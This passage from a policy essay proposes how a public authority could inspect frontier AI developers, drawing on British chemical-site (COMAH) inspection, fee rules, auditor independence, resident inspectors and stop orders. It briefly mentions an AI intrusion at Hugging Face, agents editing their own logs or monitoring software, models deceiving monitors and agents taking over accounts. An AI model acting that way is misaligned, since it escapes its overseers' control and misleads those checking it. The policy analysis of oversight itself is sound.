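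Several tools could protect a developer's secrets during an inspection, though some are not ready.

| Tool | Purpose | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Secure reading room | Inspectors read secret documents on site without taking copies | Yes, other industries use them |
| Read-only accounts that expire | Inspectors search logs but cannot change them, and lose access afterwards | Yes |
| Audit trail | The company can see which files inspectors opened | Yes |
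| Controlled interface to a model | Inspectors study parts of a model's workings without holding its weights | Yes, for some methods |
| Hashes of logs and models | Inspectors can tell whether anyone has changed a file | Yes |
| Secure enclave | Protected hardware runs a test while hiding each side's secrets from the other | In small trials |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The company proves a fact about a model without revealing the model | Yes, but too inefficient for large models |
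| Hardware attestation | Chips provide evidence of what software they ran | Not ready for checking a whole company |

Companies already use secure rooms and temporary accounts during mergers. A small "clean team" reads a competitor's secrets and stays out of decisions where knowing them would give an unfair advantage. An AI authority could similarly bar an inspector who had read one developer's training methods from advising another.

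A company could, with little computing, produce a hash of each day's logs and send it to the authority. An inspector arriving months later could then tell whether anyone had edited the logs since. The authority would hold only the hashes, so anyone who broke into its computers would learn nothing about the company's research. But a hash cannot show that a log was complete or accurate on the day the company made it, so inspectors would still need to compare the logs with computing records.

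The more ambitious tools would reduce how much inspectors need to trust the company. OpenMined, which makes privacy software, has tested secure enclaves on Nvidia chips with Anthropic and AISI, though only on small systems outside normal use. Enclaves also require all parties to be online at once. Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually let a company prove that it had run a particular test on a particular model, but Charnock and colleagues think the proofs must become more efficient before anyone can use them reliably at scale.

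An authority does not need to wait for these and could start with a locked room at the developer's office, computers on which inspectors can read the logs but not copy them, and two people present whenever an inspector opens the most sensitive files. Charnock and colleagues suggest that each company appoint one person to coordinate the visit, since setting up secure access takes staff time. An inspector would still need to know enough about AI to recognise a dangerous permission or a misleading log in the few hours available.

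## Inspectors' expertise, pay and independence

No single inspector has all the expertise needed to inspect a large chemical works. According to Focus on Enforcement's *Review of Enforcement in the Chemicals Industry (COMAH)* (2013), a British government review, an inspection could involve four or five inspectors, some of them specialists, spending several days on site. An AI authority would need teams with a similar mix of expertise, and would have to recruit them from a field in which many of the experts work for the companies it inspects.

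### Who makes up an inspection team

The British team is led by a regulatory inspector, who knows the law, plans the work at the site and decides which specialists to bring. Suppose the team worries that a storage tank could overfill. A process safety specialist works out how much liquid would escape and how far the vapour would spread. A control systems specialist checks the level sensor and the shut-off valve, while a mechanical engineer checks the condition of the tank and pipes. A human factors specialist assesses whether the operators would notice the alarm and have time to respond. An officer from the environmental regulator examines how the spill could reach the drains and the river.

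New HSE inspectors normally train for about two years, working beside experienced colleagues and studying for a diploma in health and safety regulation. Specialists usually join later in their careers, with an engineering or science degree and some years in industry, so they have more to learn about the law than about the plant.

Specialists have been hard to find. Focus on Enforcement reported in 2013 that the authority had only recently filled some long-standing vacancies, including some for mechanical engineers. The Environment Agency had meanwhile reduced the number of its inspectors who dealt with COMAH sites so that those who remained would spend more of their time on these sites and get better at inspecting them.

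Companies told the reviewers that they generally respected the inspectors' knowledge. Some particularly valued the specialists for their expert opinions and their view of the whole industry. The companies complained mostly about turnover. An inspector might leave a site within two years, just as the company was getting to know them, and the replacement might reach a different conclusion about the same equipment.

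Italy draws specialists from a national pool. Pirone and Vallerotonda (2026), in *Inspections, control and maintenance activities of critical technical elements of environmental relevance*, describe the role of INAIL, the public body that protects Italian workers against injury and occupational disease. INAIL supplies 130 technicians from a central research department and 36 local units. They join the commissions that inspect Seveso sites, help assess safety reports and investigate major accidents. The research department also studies subjects such as ageing equipment, so the people who develop a method can try it on a real plant.

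A government could use its AI researchers in the same way. In Britain, AISI could remain a research institute and lend staff to a separate inspection authority, which would supply the lead inspectors and the legal powers. However, companies might tell AISI less if its researchers could later return as inspectors. A pool of experts also doesn't guarantee inspections, as Italy's low inspection rate in 2012–2014 showed.

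An AI inspection team would need some of the same skills as a COMAH team. With little retraining, a human factors specialist could examine how engineers approve agents' permissions. Instead of a control systems specialist, the team would need someone who understands the software that monitors and restricts agents, and a security specialist would check who can copy a model. The hardest role to fill would be the equivalent of the process safety specialist, who would have to understand how training changes a model's behaviour. Few people outside the frontier developers have trained a model as large as theirs.

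### What the operator pays for

British operators pay for almost everything the authority does at their sites. HSE's *Competent Authority guidance on cost recovery for COMAH activities* (2025) lists the chargeable work, which includes reading safety reports, preparing for visits, inspecting, writing up the findings and checking the operator's response. Operators also pay for investigations of serious accidents and for the time officials spend deciding whether to prosecute. Charging stops when a court issues a summons or, in Scotland, when the case reaches the public prosecutor.

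The authority doesn't charge for examining the off-site emergency plan, or for defending an appeal against one of its notices once the tribunal has received the appeal. Advice is free to a company that COMAH does not yet cover. At most upper-tier sites, HSE also charges for ordinary health and safety work, such as checking guards on machinery. Lower-tier operators pay for such work only if they break the law, at a rate that HSE raised to £188 an hour in April 2026.

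HSE charges £218 an hour for COMAH work, which covers the inspector's salary and a share of travel, management, scientific support, offices and computers. The environmental regulators calculate their own rates and bill separately for joint visits.

The table shows HSE's part of the bill for three imaginary sites, assuming an inspector works 7.5 chargeable hours a day.

| Work in one year | Inspector days | Hours | HSE charge |
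|---|---|---|---|
| One inspector checks one topic at a small depot | 2 | 15 | £3,270 |
| Three inspectors spend three days each at a large works, and as long again preparing and writing up | 18 | 135 | £29,430 |
| The same visit, in a year when HSE also spends 20 days on the site's safety report | 38 | 285 | £62,130 |

Actual bills have varied just as widely. In 2011/12, according to Focus on Enforcement, about 200 companies that made or stored chemicals paid an average of £17,500 each, but a few large sites paid much of the total. Half of all COMAH sites, excluding Britain's eight refineries, were billed less than £5,000. An investigation after a major incident could add £100,000.

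An operator who disputes an invoice first discusses it informally with the authority, and can then use a formal procedure. Complaints about the charging system as a whole go to senior officials and, if they can't settle them, to a COMAH Cost Recovery Review Group. The authority doesn't charge for the time it spends on these disputes, or on the first three stages of a challenge to an inspector's decision. In 2013 companies told the reviewers that they were reluctant to challenge decisions, partly because doing so might increase their bill. They also feared damaging their relationship with the inspector, which charging rules can't prevent.

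### Whether the fees compromise the regulator

Companies fund the British regulator that inspects them, but there is little reason to suspect that this makes it lenient. An operator cannot choose its inspector, bargain over the rate or cancel a visit to save money, and a government minister approves the rates. If the fees distort anything, they probably encourage too much inspection, since more hours bring in more income.

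Companies made this complaint to Focus on Enforcement, which identified charges as the industry's main irritant. Some companies called them an "operator tax". One company's yearly charge had risen from an average of £20,000 to £120,000, and others had paid for the time new inspectors spent reading their predecessors' notes. The authority had deliberately increased its scrutiny of companies that were cutting staff and investment, so these charges don't prove that inspectors invented work. But the suspicion is hard to dispel when companies are charged by the hour with no upper limit.

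Worse, some companies had become reluctant to ask for advice, because it might cost money and lead to another chargeable visit. An AI authority should avoid this, since its inspectors and the developers would still be working out what good practice is. It could charge each developer a fixed yearly fee for advice and routine visits, and bill by the hour only for investigations and for checking that the developer had corrected serious faults.

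### When the company chooses its own auditor

A company that hires a private auditor has much more influence over its inspector than an operator that pays HSE. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain polluting factories had to have a yearly environmental audit, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. An auditor who reported too much pollution could expect to lose the customer.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years. They worked with the state's pollution regulator and chose 233 of 473 factories at random for the new system. The other 240 continued to hire their own auditors. Under the new system, the researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each factory and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random sample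 of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their measurements were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of the factories broke the limit for particles of soot and dust, but repeat measurements put the share at 59 per cent. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant. The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest ones cut it most.

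Some auditors worked in both groups and reported more honestly under the new system, so a few dishonest people alone do not explain the old results. The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so the experiment cannot show how much each change contributed. An authority that copied only the central fund might see less improvement.

A judgement about an AI model's risk is also harder for a second evaluator to check than a chimney reading, which an engineer can verify with a second probe. METR's staff disagreed among themselves about some of what they saw at Anthropic. Repeat checks would work better for the factual parts of an assessment, such as whether a research agent had the permissions the company listed.

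COMAH already has the most important features of the new system, because the authority chooses the inspector and the operator cannot replace one it dislikes. Illinois will begin audits of AI developers in 2028. If each developer can choose and pay its own auditor, and no one repeats the auditors' work, Illinois will have the same arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

### Who could inspect an AI developer

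The government bodies that know most about frontier AI are small and do not employ inspectors in HSE's sense. AISI, the largest of the specialist testing institutes, had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025. In the United States, Congress set aside up to $10 million in 2024 for the institute that is now CAISI. The EU AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but only some of them work on the safety of the most capable models, because the office also promotes the use of AI and carries out other parts of the AI Act.

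Pay is the obvious difficulty. In 2025 AISI advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000 a year, which is high for the British civil service. Anthropic was advertising research posts at more than $300,000, not counting any shares in the company. Specialists give up a lot of money to join AISI, and can double their salary by leaving and still work on the same subject.

Fees charged to developers could fund better salaries. If an AI inspector cost £600,000 a year, including overheads, and worked 1,600 chargeable hours, the authority would have to charge £375 an hour. The 24 permanent inspectors that six developers might need would cost £14.4 million a year, or £2.4 million per developer. CAISI's whole allocation for 2024 would have paid for only about half of these inspectors, but £2.4 million a year would be a very small expense for a frontier developer.

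Money alone would not be enough to recruit the necessary experts. Civil service rules may prevent an authority from paying an inspector more than its own chief executive, and some experts would rather build models than inspect them. An authority could offer short appointments, as universities do for visiting researchers, but it would then lose people just as they learned how to inspect.

Governments already rely on non-profits for expertise they lack. METR has a paid contract to advise the EU AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI, and AISI is one of METR's partners and funders. If METR's ties to AI companies compromise its judgement, some of what these public bodies know about the companies may be unreliable.

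*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives think the existing evaluators are too close to the leading companies. One official said that the companies had the most expertise and should agree among themselves on what they wanted. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. This would provide expert reviewers, but each developer would have to reveal its secrets to competitors who would benefit from finding fault.

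Ordinary consultancies are more independent of the AI research community, and the defence contractor Booz Allen already evaluates AI systems for clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Curi that many evaluations focus on performance and omit critical matters, such as how often a model's code contains security flaws. A consultancy might correct that, but it would have its own conflict of interest if it hoped to sell other services to the companies it assessed.

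### Can METR check Anthropic?

Gyges has made the most detailed case against relying on METR. An accountant who has lived with or dated someone at a company would normally have to withdraw from its audit, and Gyges argues that METR's staff would often have to withdraw under the same rule. Gyges says METR's work at Anthropic would mostly consist of people "hanging out with their friends or their boss' friends".

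Some ties between outside evaluators and AI labs are documented. One of the lead outside investigators of the intrusion at Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson told Curi that Christiano joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to work at METR.

Gyges also objects to METR's funding. Coefficient Giving, a large charitable funder, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges accepts that METR has mostly cut its ties with Coefficient, but points to $10 million METR received through a Coefficient-funded programme at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. Gyges suspects that everyone expected this money to reach METR, but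 admits to having no proof.

Anthropic has thousands of employees, while METR has told journalists that it has about 35. METR placed six people at Anthropic, so doing the same at six developers would take roughly its entire staff. It is trying to grow, and reported in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

#### METR's reply

METR says that accurate and impartial assessments are its highest priority. Its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. It has never taken money from AI companies, and it refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. Its donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and people who work at the trading firm Jane Street.

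The rule on donations addresses part of Gyges's objection. In its summary of the rule, METR mentions companies' employees but not their investors, who also gain if a company looks safe. Gyges estimates that the free tokens METR accepts from developers are worth millions of dollars. With $71 million in commitments, METR could perhaps buy some of these tokens at the market price.

METR's published work is better evidence of its independence than its policy is. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report, and in November it criticised the next one too. An evaluator that mainly wanted to please its friends would probably have kept quiet both times.

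METR's dependence on access is harder to defend, and METR has been unusually frank about it. In its report on the pilot with four developers, METR admitted that the need for good working relationships had influenced how it worked. It let companies withdraw without a public announcement, challenged relatively few redactions, and avoided inviting obvious comparisons between companies. It also sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main conclusions. METR stands by its findings, but a public inspector would have no reason to make these concessions.

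METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluations of AI models since 2023. METR carried out 12 in partnership with the developers and three without any company's involvement. Those three were of models that anyone could download, from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. METR can also test a released model without its developer's help, but it has to ask the developer for access to an unreleased research agent.

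*Clarifying METR's auditing role* reproduces an older statement in which METR wrote that it had not meant to claim that it provided "meaningful oversight or accountability". Its priority was to develop methods that governments and other auditors could use. This was a sensible role for a small research organisation, but it became a problem when companies and governments needed an inspector and METR was the most qualified candidate.

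METR lacks HSE's legal powers, but Gyges goes too far in treating METR's ties as disqualifying, given what METR has published. The ties matter most when METR reports something reassuring and Anthropic has redacted the evidence, because outsiders then can't tell whether METR's judgement was careful or just friendly.

### Rules for independent evaluators

Under Anthropic's own test of independence, evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Operational independence is difficult to achieve, because an evaluator who works at Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's equipment depends on the company in practice.

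The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has published a longer standard called AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that it leaves large gaps. Its employment check does not cover recently ended jobs, past consulting or offers of future work. Its rules on family and friends are lenient, and it allows an evaluator's donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman imagines a man who leaves the AI company he founded with his sister, gives her his shares and starts an evaluation organisation with money from their father, the company's first investor. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a well-paid job there.

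The example is absurd, but a rule could deal with each part of it. Evaluators could be required to wait two years before assessing a former employer, and two years before joining a company they had assessed. Anyone with a close relative at a company could assess a different one. There are only about six frontier developers, and most experts could still assess four or five of them. But no rule of this kind removes the pressure that Bak-Coleman and METR both describe, which is that an evaluator who writes a harsh report may not get to write another.

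*Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo Research, unlike METR, generally asks the organisations it works for to pay the market rate, on the grounds that evaluation should become a normal profession. Apollo refuses fees that depend on the result and excludes staff with a financial interest in the company. It still has to consider whether the company will give it another contract. Refusing payment does not remove this pressure, because METR still has to consider whether the company will invite it back.

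| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Can the company end it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMAH inspection | The authority | The operator, at a fixed hourly rate | No |
| Gujarat, old system | The factory | The factory | Yes, by hiring someone else |
| Gujarat, new system | Researchers, at random | A central fund | No |
| Apollo Research | The client | The client, at market rates | Yes, by not renewing the contract |
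| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic invites, METR agrees | METR's donors, with free tokens from companies | Yes |

A legislature could adopt the Gujarat system and keep the existing evaluators. Developers would pay into a fund, and a public authority would use it to hire METR, Apollo and others. The authority would assign evaluators to developers, and only the authority could end an assignment. Random assignment would often be impractical, since an expert in biological weapons cannot replace one in computer security. The authority could still change the pairings regularly and ask a second team to repeat part of each assessment.

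### Inspectors who stay on site

A government inspector with secure pay and legal powers can also become too close to a company, especially after years in the same building. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has tried to prevent this since it began placing resident inspectors at power plants in the late 1970s. Its long-standing practice is to have at least two at each site. They have offices there, walk around the plant daily and can enter without notice. Inspectors may normally stay at one plant for no more than seven years and may not own shares in nuclear companies. As in Britain, the industry pays most of the regulator's costs.

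Resident inspectors can miss serious problems. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor, leaving only a steel lining about a centimetre thick to hold back the cooling water. The commission's review found that its inspectors had known of several symptoms, including acid deposits on air coolers and filters that kept clogging, but had not connected them. The commission's inspector general also found that, months earlier, officials had let the plant postpone a shutdown for inspection, largely to spare the owner the expense. The residents had been close enough to see the warning signs, but officials who did not work at the plant made the decision to wait, so a rule on rotating residents would not have changed it.

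Large American banks also have dedicated teams of supervisors, which Amodei cited as a model when he proposed embedded evaluators. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a professor at Columbia University, to examine why its supervision had failed before the financial crisis. Beim found a culture in which staff were too deferential to the banks and afraid to disagree with their own superiors. These supervisors had legal powers and did not depend on the banks for their salaries.

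The failure of Silicon Valley Bank is a more recent warning. The bank collapsed on 10 March 2023, a day after customers withdrew more than $40 billion. In its *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank*, the Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the bank's managers first but also severely criticised its own staff. Its supervisors had not fully understood how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew, and when they found weaknesses, they failed to make the bank correct them quickly enough.

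When it collapsed, the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. In examinations in 2020, 2021 and 2022, supervisors noticed faults in how it managed the risk of rising interest rates but issued no formal findings about them. They then spent more than seven months preparing an agreement to require broader improvements, and the bank failed before they delivered it. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before reaching a conclusion. Between 2016 and 2022 the number of Federal Reserve supervisors fell by 3 per cent, while the banking industry's assets grew by 37 per cent.

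The supervisors already knew about many of the faults, so better access would not have solved this problem. AI inspectors could easily behave the same way. They would be assessing a technology with few agreed standards, at companies whose staff knew more than they did, so waiting for more evidence would usually seem reasonable. In seven months, a developer might replace the model that worried the inspectors several times.

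Visiting inspectors have less time than residents to become friends with a company's staff, and they can compare companies. They also take longer to understand what they see, and the complaints about turnover at COMAH sites show that companies dislike explaining everything again to new inspectors. An AI authority that used both visiting and resident inspectors could limit residents to about two years at one developer and replace them one at a time. Seven years would be far too long, because hardly any of the models or safeguards an inspector first learned about would still be in use.

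Rotating inspectors poses a risk at AI labs that it does not pose at nuclear plants, because an inspector reassigned from Anthropic to OpenAI carries knowledge that OpenAI would pay a great deal for. The authority could give inspectors other work for several months between postings, but it would then need more inspectors to cover the gaps. It could also rotate them between developers and its own headquarters, where they would review other teams' findings and ask why a company had not fixed a fault reported months earlier.

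## What the authority can order after an inspection

A British inspector who finds a serious danger at a chemical plant can order the operator to stop the activity the same day, without asking a court. Few inspections lead to such an order. The authority can respond with anything from advice to a criminal prosecution, and each response has its own legal test.

| Response | Legal test | Who decides | Effect of an appeal |
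|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | None | Inspector | Nothing to suspend |
| Letter requiring action | The operator falls short of COMAH | Inspector | The operator can use the authority's own challenge procedure |
| Improvement notice | A breach that is continuing, or is likely to continue or recur | Inspector | Suspends the notice |
| Prohibition notice | A risk of serious personal injury | Inspector | The notice stays in force unless a tribunal suspends it |
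| COMAH prohibition | Seriously deficient measures against major accidents | Competent authority, which must act | The same as for a prohibition notice |
| Seizure | Reasonable cause to believe that an object or substance is an imminent danger | Inspector | The power comes with no appeal |
| Prosecution | In England and Wales, a realistic prospect of conviction and a public interest in prosecuting | HSE or the environmental regulator; in Scotland, the public prosecutor | The court decides the case |

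### From advice to a stop order

An inspection report can contain recommendations and required actions. HSE uses recommendations for precautions beyond the legal minimum, and its inspectors do not check whether the operator followed them. Inspectors do check required actions, and an operator who ignores one will probably face formal enforcement.

An improvement notice is the usual next step. According to HSE's *Types of notice*, the inspector must name the legal duty the operator is breaching, give reasons and allow at least 21 days to fix the breach. The notice may not demand more than the law does, and it must require something the operator can finish. An inspector can order a company to fit a guard to a machine by a certain date, or to set up a maintenance system by then, but not to keep the guard in good condition indefinitely. At an AI lab, a notice to "monitor agents properly" would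 not meet this requirement, but a notice to install, by 1 March, a system that records every agent's actions would.

An inspector who believes that an activity involves, or will involve, a risk of serious personal injury can serve a prohibition notice even if no one has broken the law. The absence of normal precautions, such as qualified staff, can support that belief. Inspectors sometimes serve both kinds of notice at once, for example to stop the use of an unguarded press and to correct the poor maintenance that left it unguarded.

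Inspectors can delay the ban, but only if stopping at once would be more dangerous than carrying on, as it could be in the middle of a chemical process. Disobeying either kind of notice is a crime, and Birkett Long's *Enforcement action* mentions unlimited fines and prison as possible penalties.

Under the section of the 1974 Act headed *Power to deal with cause of imminent danger*, inspectors can seize an object or substance and make it harmless, destroying it if necessary. They must then give the operator a signed report. Rushmoor Borough Council's *Enforcing health and safety* describes using this power on machinery too, by removing fuses or taking the keys to a plant room. At a data centre, cutting off the electricity would work better than confiscating a model, because a copy of the model could keep running on any computer that still had electricity.

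Prosecution is the final option, and the authority may issue a warning or formal caution instead. The Environment Agency (2025) does not accept regulatory appeals against its decisions to prosecute, because prosecutors must already keep every case under review.

### Closing a site before an accident

Article 19 of the Seveso directive requires countries to prohibit the use of a site, or any part of it, if the operator's measures to prevent or limit major accidents are "seriously deficient". Regulation 23 of *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* places this duty on the British authority. The duty applies even if nobody has been hurt and nothing has leaked. For example, the authority could be obliged to stop deliveries to a fuel depot that had no working protection against overfilling its tanks.

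The Seveso duty is compulsory and depends on the state of the precautions, including those that protect the environment, whereas the inspector's ordinary power is optional and depends on a risk of injury to people. In practice the authority keeps some discretion under the duty, because it must judge which deficiencies are serious.

In making that judgement, the authority must take into account any serious failure to carry out actions it required after an earlier inspection, which makes the decision less subjective. It may also close a site whose operator has missed the deadline for a notification, safety report or other required information, so an operator cannot avoid a ban by withholding the document that would reveal the danger.

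The Seveso test would work better for AI than the test for an ordinary prohibition notice, which requires a risk of serious personal injury. The intrusion at Hugging Face injured nobody, and an inspector would probably have failed to show such a risk beforehand. It would have been easier to show that a company was testing its models' hacking skills, with reduced safeguards, in an environment that might not contain the models.

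AI has few agreed standards for judging a deficiency, so an authority could begin with the criterion about failure to act on earlier inspections. Suppose inspectors tell a developer in June that its agents can edit their own logs. The developer agrees to prevent this by August, but in October the agents can still edit them. The authority would have a strong case for restricting those agents without having to settle how dangerous the underlying model was.

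### What notices and fines have achieved

A recent Scottish case shows that a notice can work much faster than a prosecution. HSE's *Six-figure fine for ExxonMobil after five leaks of extremely flammable hydrocarbons* describes a routine inspection of the company's upper-tier ethylene plant in Fife on 21 May 2019. The inspectors smelled gas, and a worker confirmed that an overhead pipe was leaking. The company had known about the leak for about four months and had carried on without extra precautions.

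HSE banned access to the area three days later and ordered repairs four days after that. The company fixed the leak on 13 June. While doing the checks HSE had ordered, it found another leak on a different pipe. The court fined ExxonMobil £267,000 on 25 August 2026, more than seven years after the inspection. None of the five leaks HSE identified had led to a catastrophe.

At Shell's Braefoot Bay terminal, also in Fife, a notice led the company to identify a precaution it had overlooked. Shell had replaced the arms that load propane onto ships with a different manufacturer's model, whose remote control had exposed buttons. The company treated this as a like-for-like replacement and did not fully assess the new risks. In November 2018 a technician accidentally pressed a button and released at least 250 kilograms of propane, which gave a ship's engineer cold burns. According to HSE's *Worker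 burned after Shell safety failures triggered violent propane release*, an improvement notice then prompted a review in which Shell found that it could have fitted an interlock to prevent the release.

An AI developer could easily make the same mistake by switching an existing research agent to a new model and keeping the old permissions because the agent's job has not changed.

Two refinery operators received larger fines in 2026. HSE's *Esso fined £1 million after major gas leak at Fawley refinery* attributes the partial collapse of a steel tower to corrosion that the company had identified as early as 2010. The Environment Agency's *Essar Oil fined £800,000 for exceeding permit limits 489 times* (2026) covers pollution from the Stanlow refinery.

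| Operator | Main failure | Law broken | Fine | Delay before the fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExxonMobil, Fife | Poor checks for corrosion; five gas leaks | Work equipment regulations | £267,000 | Over 7 years from the inspection |
| Shell, Braefoot Bay | Unsafe procedure; one person burned | COMAH | £450,000 | Over 7 years from the accident |
| Esso, Fawley | Neglected corrosion; gas leak, no reported injuries | Health and Safety at Work etc. Act | £1 million | Over 3 years from the leak |
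| Essar, Stanlow | Too much pollution in wastewater | Environmental permit | £800,000 | Nearly 6 years from the end of the period charged |

Only Shell's conviction was for breaching COMAH, because prosecutors can choose among several laws that apply to the same site. The fines are small for companies of this size and came too late to influence the repairs. HSE reports that ExxonMobil did not recognise the flaws in its inspections until the regulator took enforcement action, so the 2019 notices probably did more for safety than the 2026 fine.

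A seven-year wait would be far too long for AI. A fine in 2033 for the permissions a company gave a research agent in 2026 might still deter other companies, but the agent would have been out of use for years.

### What officials can order under present AI law

The European Union has the strongest powers. The European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can ask the provider to reduce a risk only if its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the Union. It may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before making a request.

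The article refers to requests, but a provider that refuses one risks a fine under Article 101. When the powers took effect in August, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could face a fine of €1.5 billion, about 1,300 times the fine at Fawley. A company can challenge the Commission's decision in the Union's courts, but the decision stays in force unless a judge suspends it.

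The Commission began using its new powers quickly but cautiously. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers began. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, had complained that the Union learned of the Hugging Face intrusion from a company's blog post, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

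On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told AI providers to "get their house in order" and mentioned possible recalls in extreme cases. The Commission had not publicly raised a recall over particular incidents before, according to Cornelißen (*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In October, a Euronews headline read "EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents" (2026). In late November, Uuk reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). The steps reported by early December were questions and requests for information, which normally come before any fine or restriction.

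Even a recall might not help with an internal model, because restriction, withdrawal and recall all concern a model's availability on the market. OpenAI did not intend to release the main model involved in the Hugging Face intrusion, so there was nothing to recall. A request to reduce risk could also apply inside a lab, but only if the Act covers the model.

American state laws rely on fines. California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, at most 0.2 per cent of yearly revenue for a developer large enough to be subject to the law's heavier duties. New York's RAISE Act has the same maximum for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Neither law lets an official order a developer to halt a training run on the spot.

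### Two proposals for a power to stop

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress.

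British law also once had an imminence test. A prohibition notice could take effect immediately only if the inspector believed the risk was imminent, but Parliament repealed that condition. Today only seizure requires imminent danger. Anthropic's bill would therefore set a higher threshold for the government to block a model than British law sets for an inspector to close a workshop.

The imminence test is particularly unsuitable for training. A model halfway through training may pose no immediate danger, but stopping is easiest then, because nobody depends on the model or has copied it yet. By the time the government could prove that a catastrophe was imminent, the company might have been using the model for months. To meet the test, the government would also need detailed evidence about a model that the company understands much better than the government does.

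Requiring a court's approval is meant to stop officials from closing a company on a weak pretext, but courts can also review a decision after officials have acted. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the US Supreme Court upheld a law that let federal inspectors stop a dangerous mining operation before any hearing. The Court relied on the need for quick action and on the mine owner's right to a prompt review afterwards. The case supports letting officials stop work before a hearing. It does not settle how serious a danger from AI would have to be to justify this, because the mining law required imminent danger.

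A month after the leak, Amodei (2026) published a more ambitious outline, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It lists five elements for a law on frontier AI: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" on AI systems that improve themselves, and control over the pace of frontier development. He would give the government power to block risky training and suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. He still rejects a general pause because he thinks it is infeasible and would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

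The waiting period resembles the COMAH rule that a new upper-tier site may not start up until the authority has given its conclusions on the safety report. Both apply even if no official has found a fault. Inspectors would have two or three months to examine the new model while its influence on its successors was still limited, and the company could plan for the delay.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The phrase means that a regulator serves the companies it is supposed to control. Sacks has a point about incentives, because Anthropic can afford compliance staff that a smaller competitor cannot, and a rule that slowed everyone equally would help whoever was ahead. But his objection is weaker against a power to stop training than against licences and paperwork for small developers, because a frontier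 company would be among the first to have its training blocked. Congress could answer much of the objection by applying the law only to the largest developers and keeping them out of decisions about their competitors.

### What a notice at a lab could name

Regulation 23 lets the authority close part of a site, and at an AI developer the choice of part would matter a great deal.

| What the notice stops | When it would fit | How a company could get round it | Main cost |
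|---|---|---|---|
| A class of agent permissions | Agents can do something that nobody checks | Grant the same ability under another name | Slower work by agents |
| Internal use of one model | A model escapes tests or deceives its monitors | Use a slightly modified copy | Staff return to an older model |
| A training run | Safeguards are not ready for the expected model | Restart the run elsewhere | Idle computers and a later release |
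| A computing cluster | Nobody can tell which job is causing the danger | Move the work to another cluster | Interrupted service for customers |

The authority should usually restrict permissions first. For example, if research agents can change the company's monitoring software without approval, a notice could ban only that action. The company could obey within minutes and ask for the ban to end once it had built an approval system. An inspector could check compliance in the permission settings and the logs.

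A ban on using one model would have to cover its copies, including versions the company has trained further. Otherwise staff could make a small change and argue that the result was a different model. The ban should still allow supervised tests, because the company would need to study the fault to correct it.

A notice against a training run should describe the model as well as the job. Developers regularly save copies of a partly trained model, so they can stop a run without losing much work. They can also resume training from a saved copy on other machines, so the notice would have to cover any further training from those copies.

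Closing a cluster would be the crudest option, since it may serve paying customers as well as researchers. But if agents have taken over accounts and staff cannot trace them, it could be the only option that works. British inspectors can serve a prohibition notice on anyone in control of an activity, including an employee. A similar AI law would let inspectors serve one on the cloud company that runs the machines.

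Some of these orders should allow a short delay because, as at a chemical plant, a sudden shutdown can itself be dangerous. For example, if an AI model helps to defend the company's network, switching it off without a replacement could let intruders in.

### Whether a lab can stop

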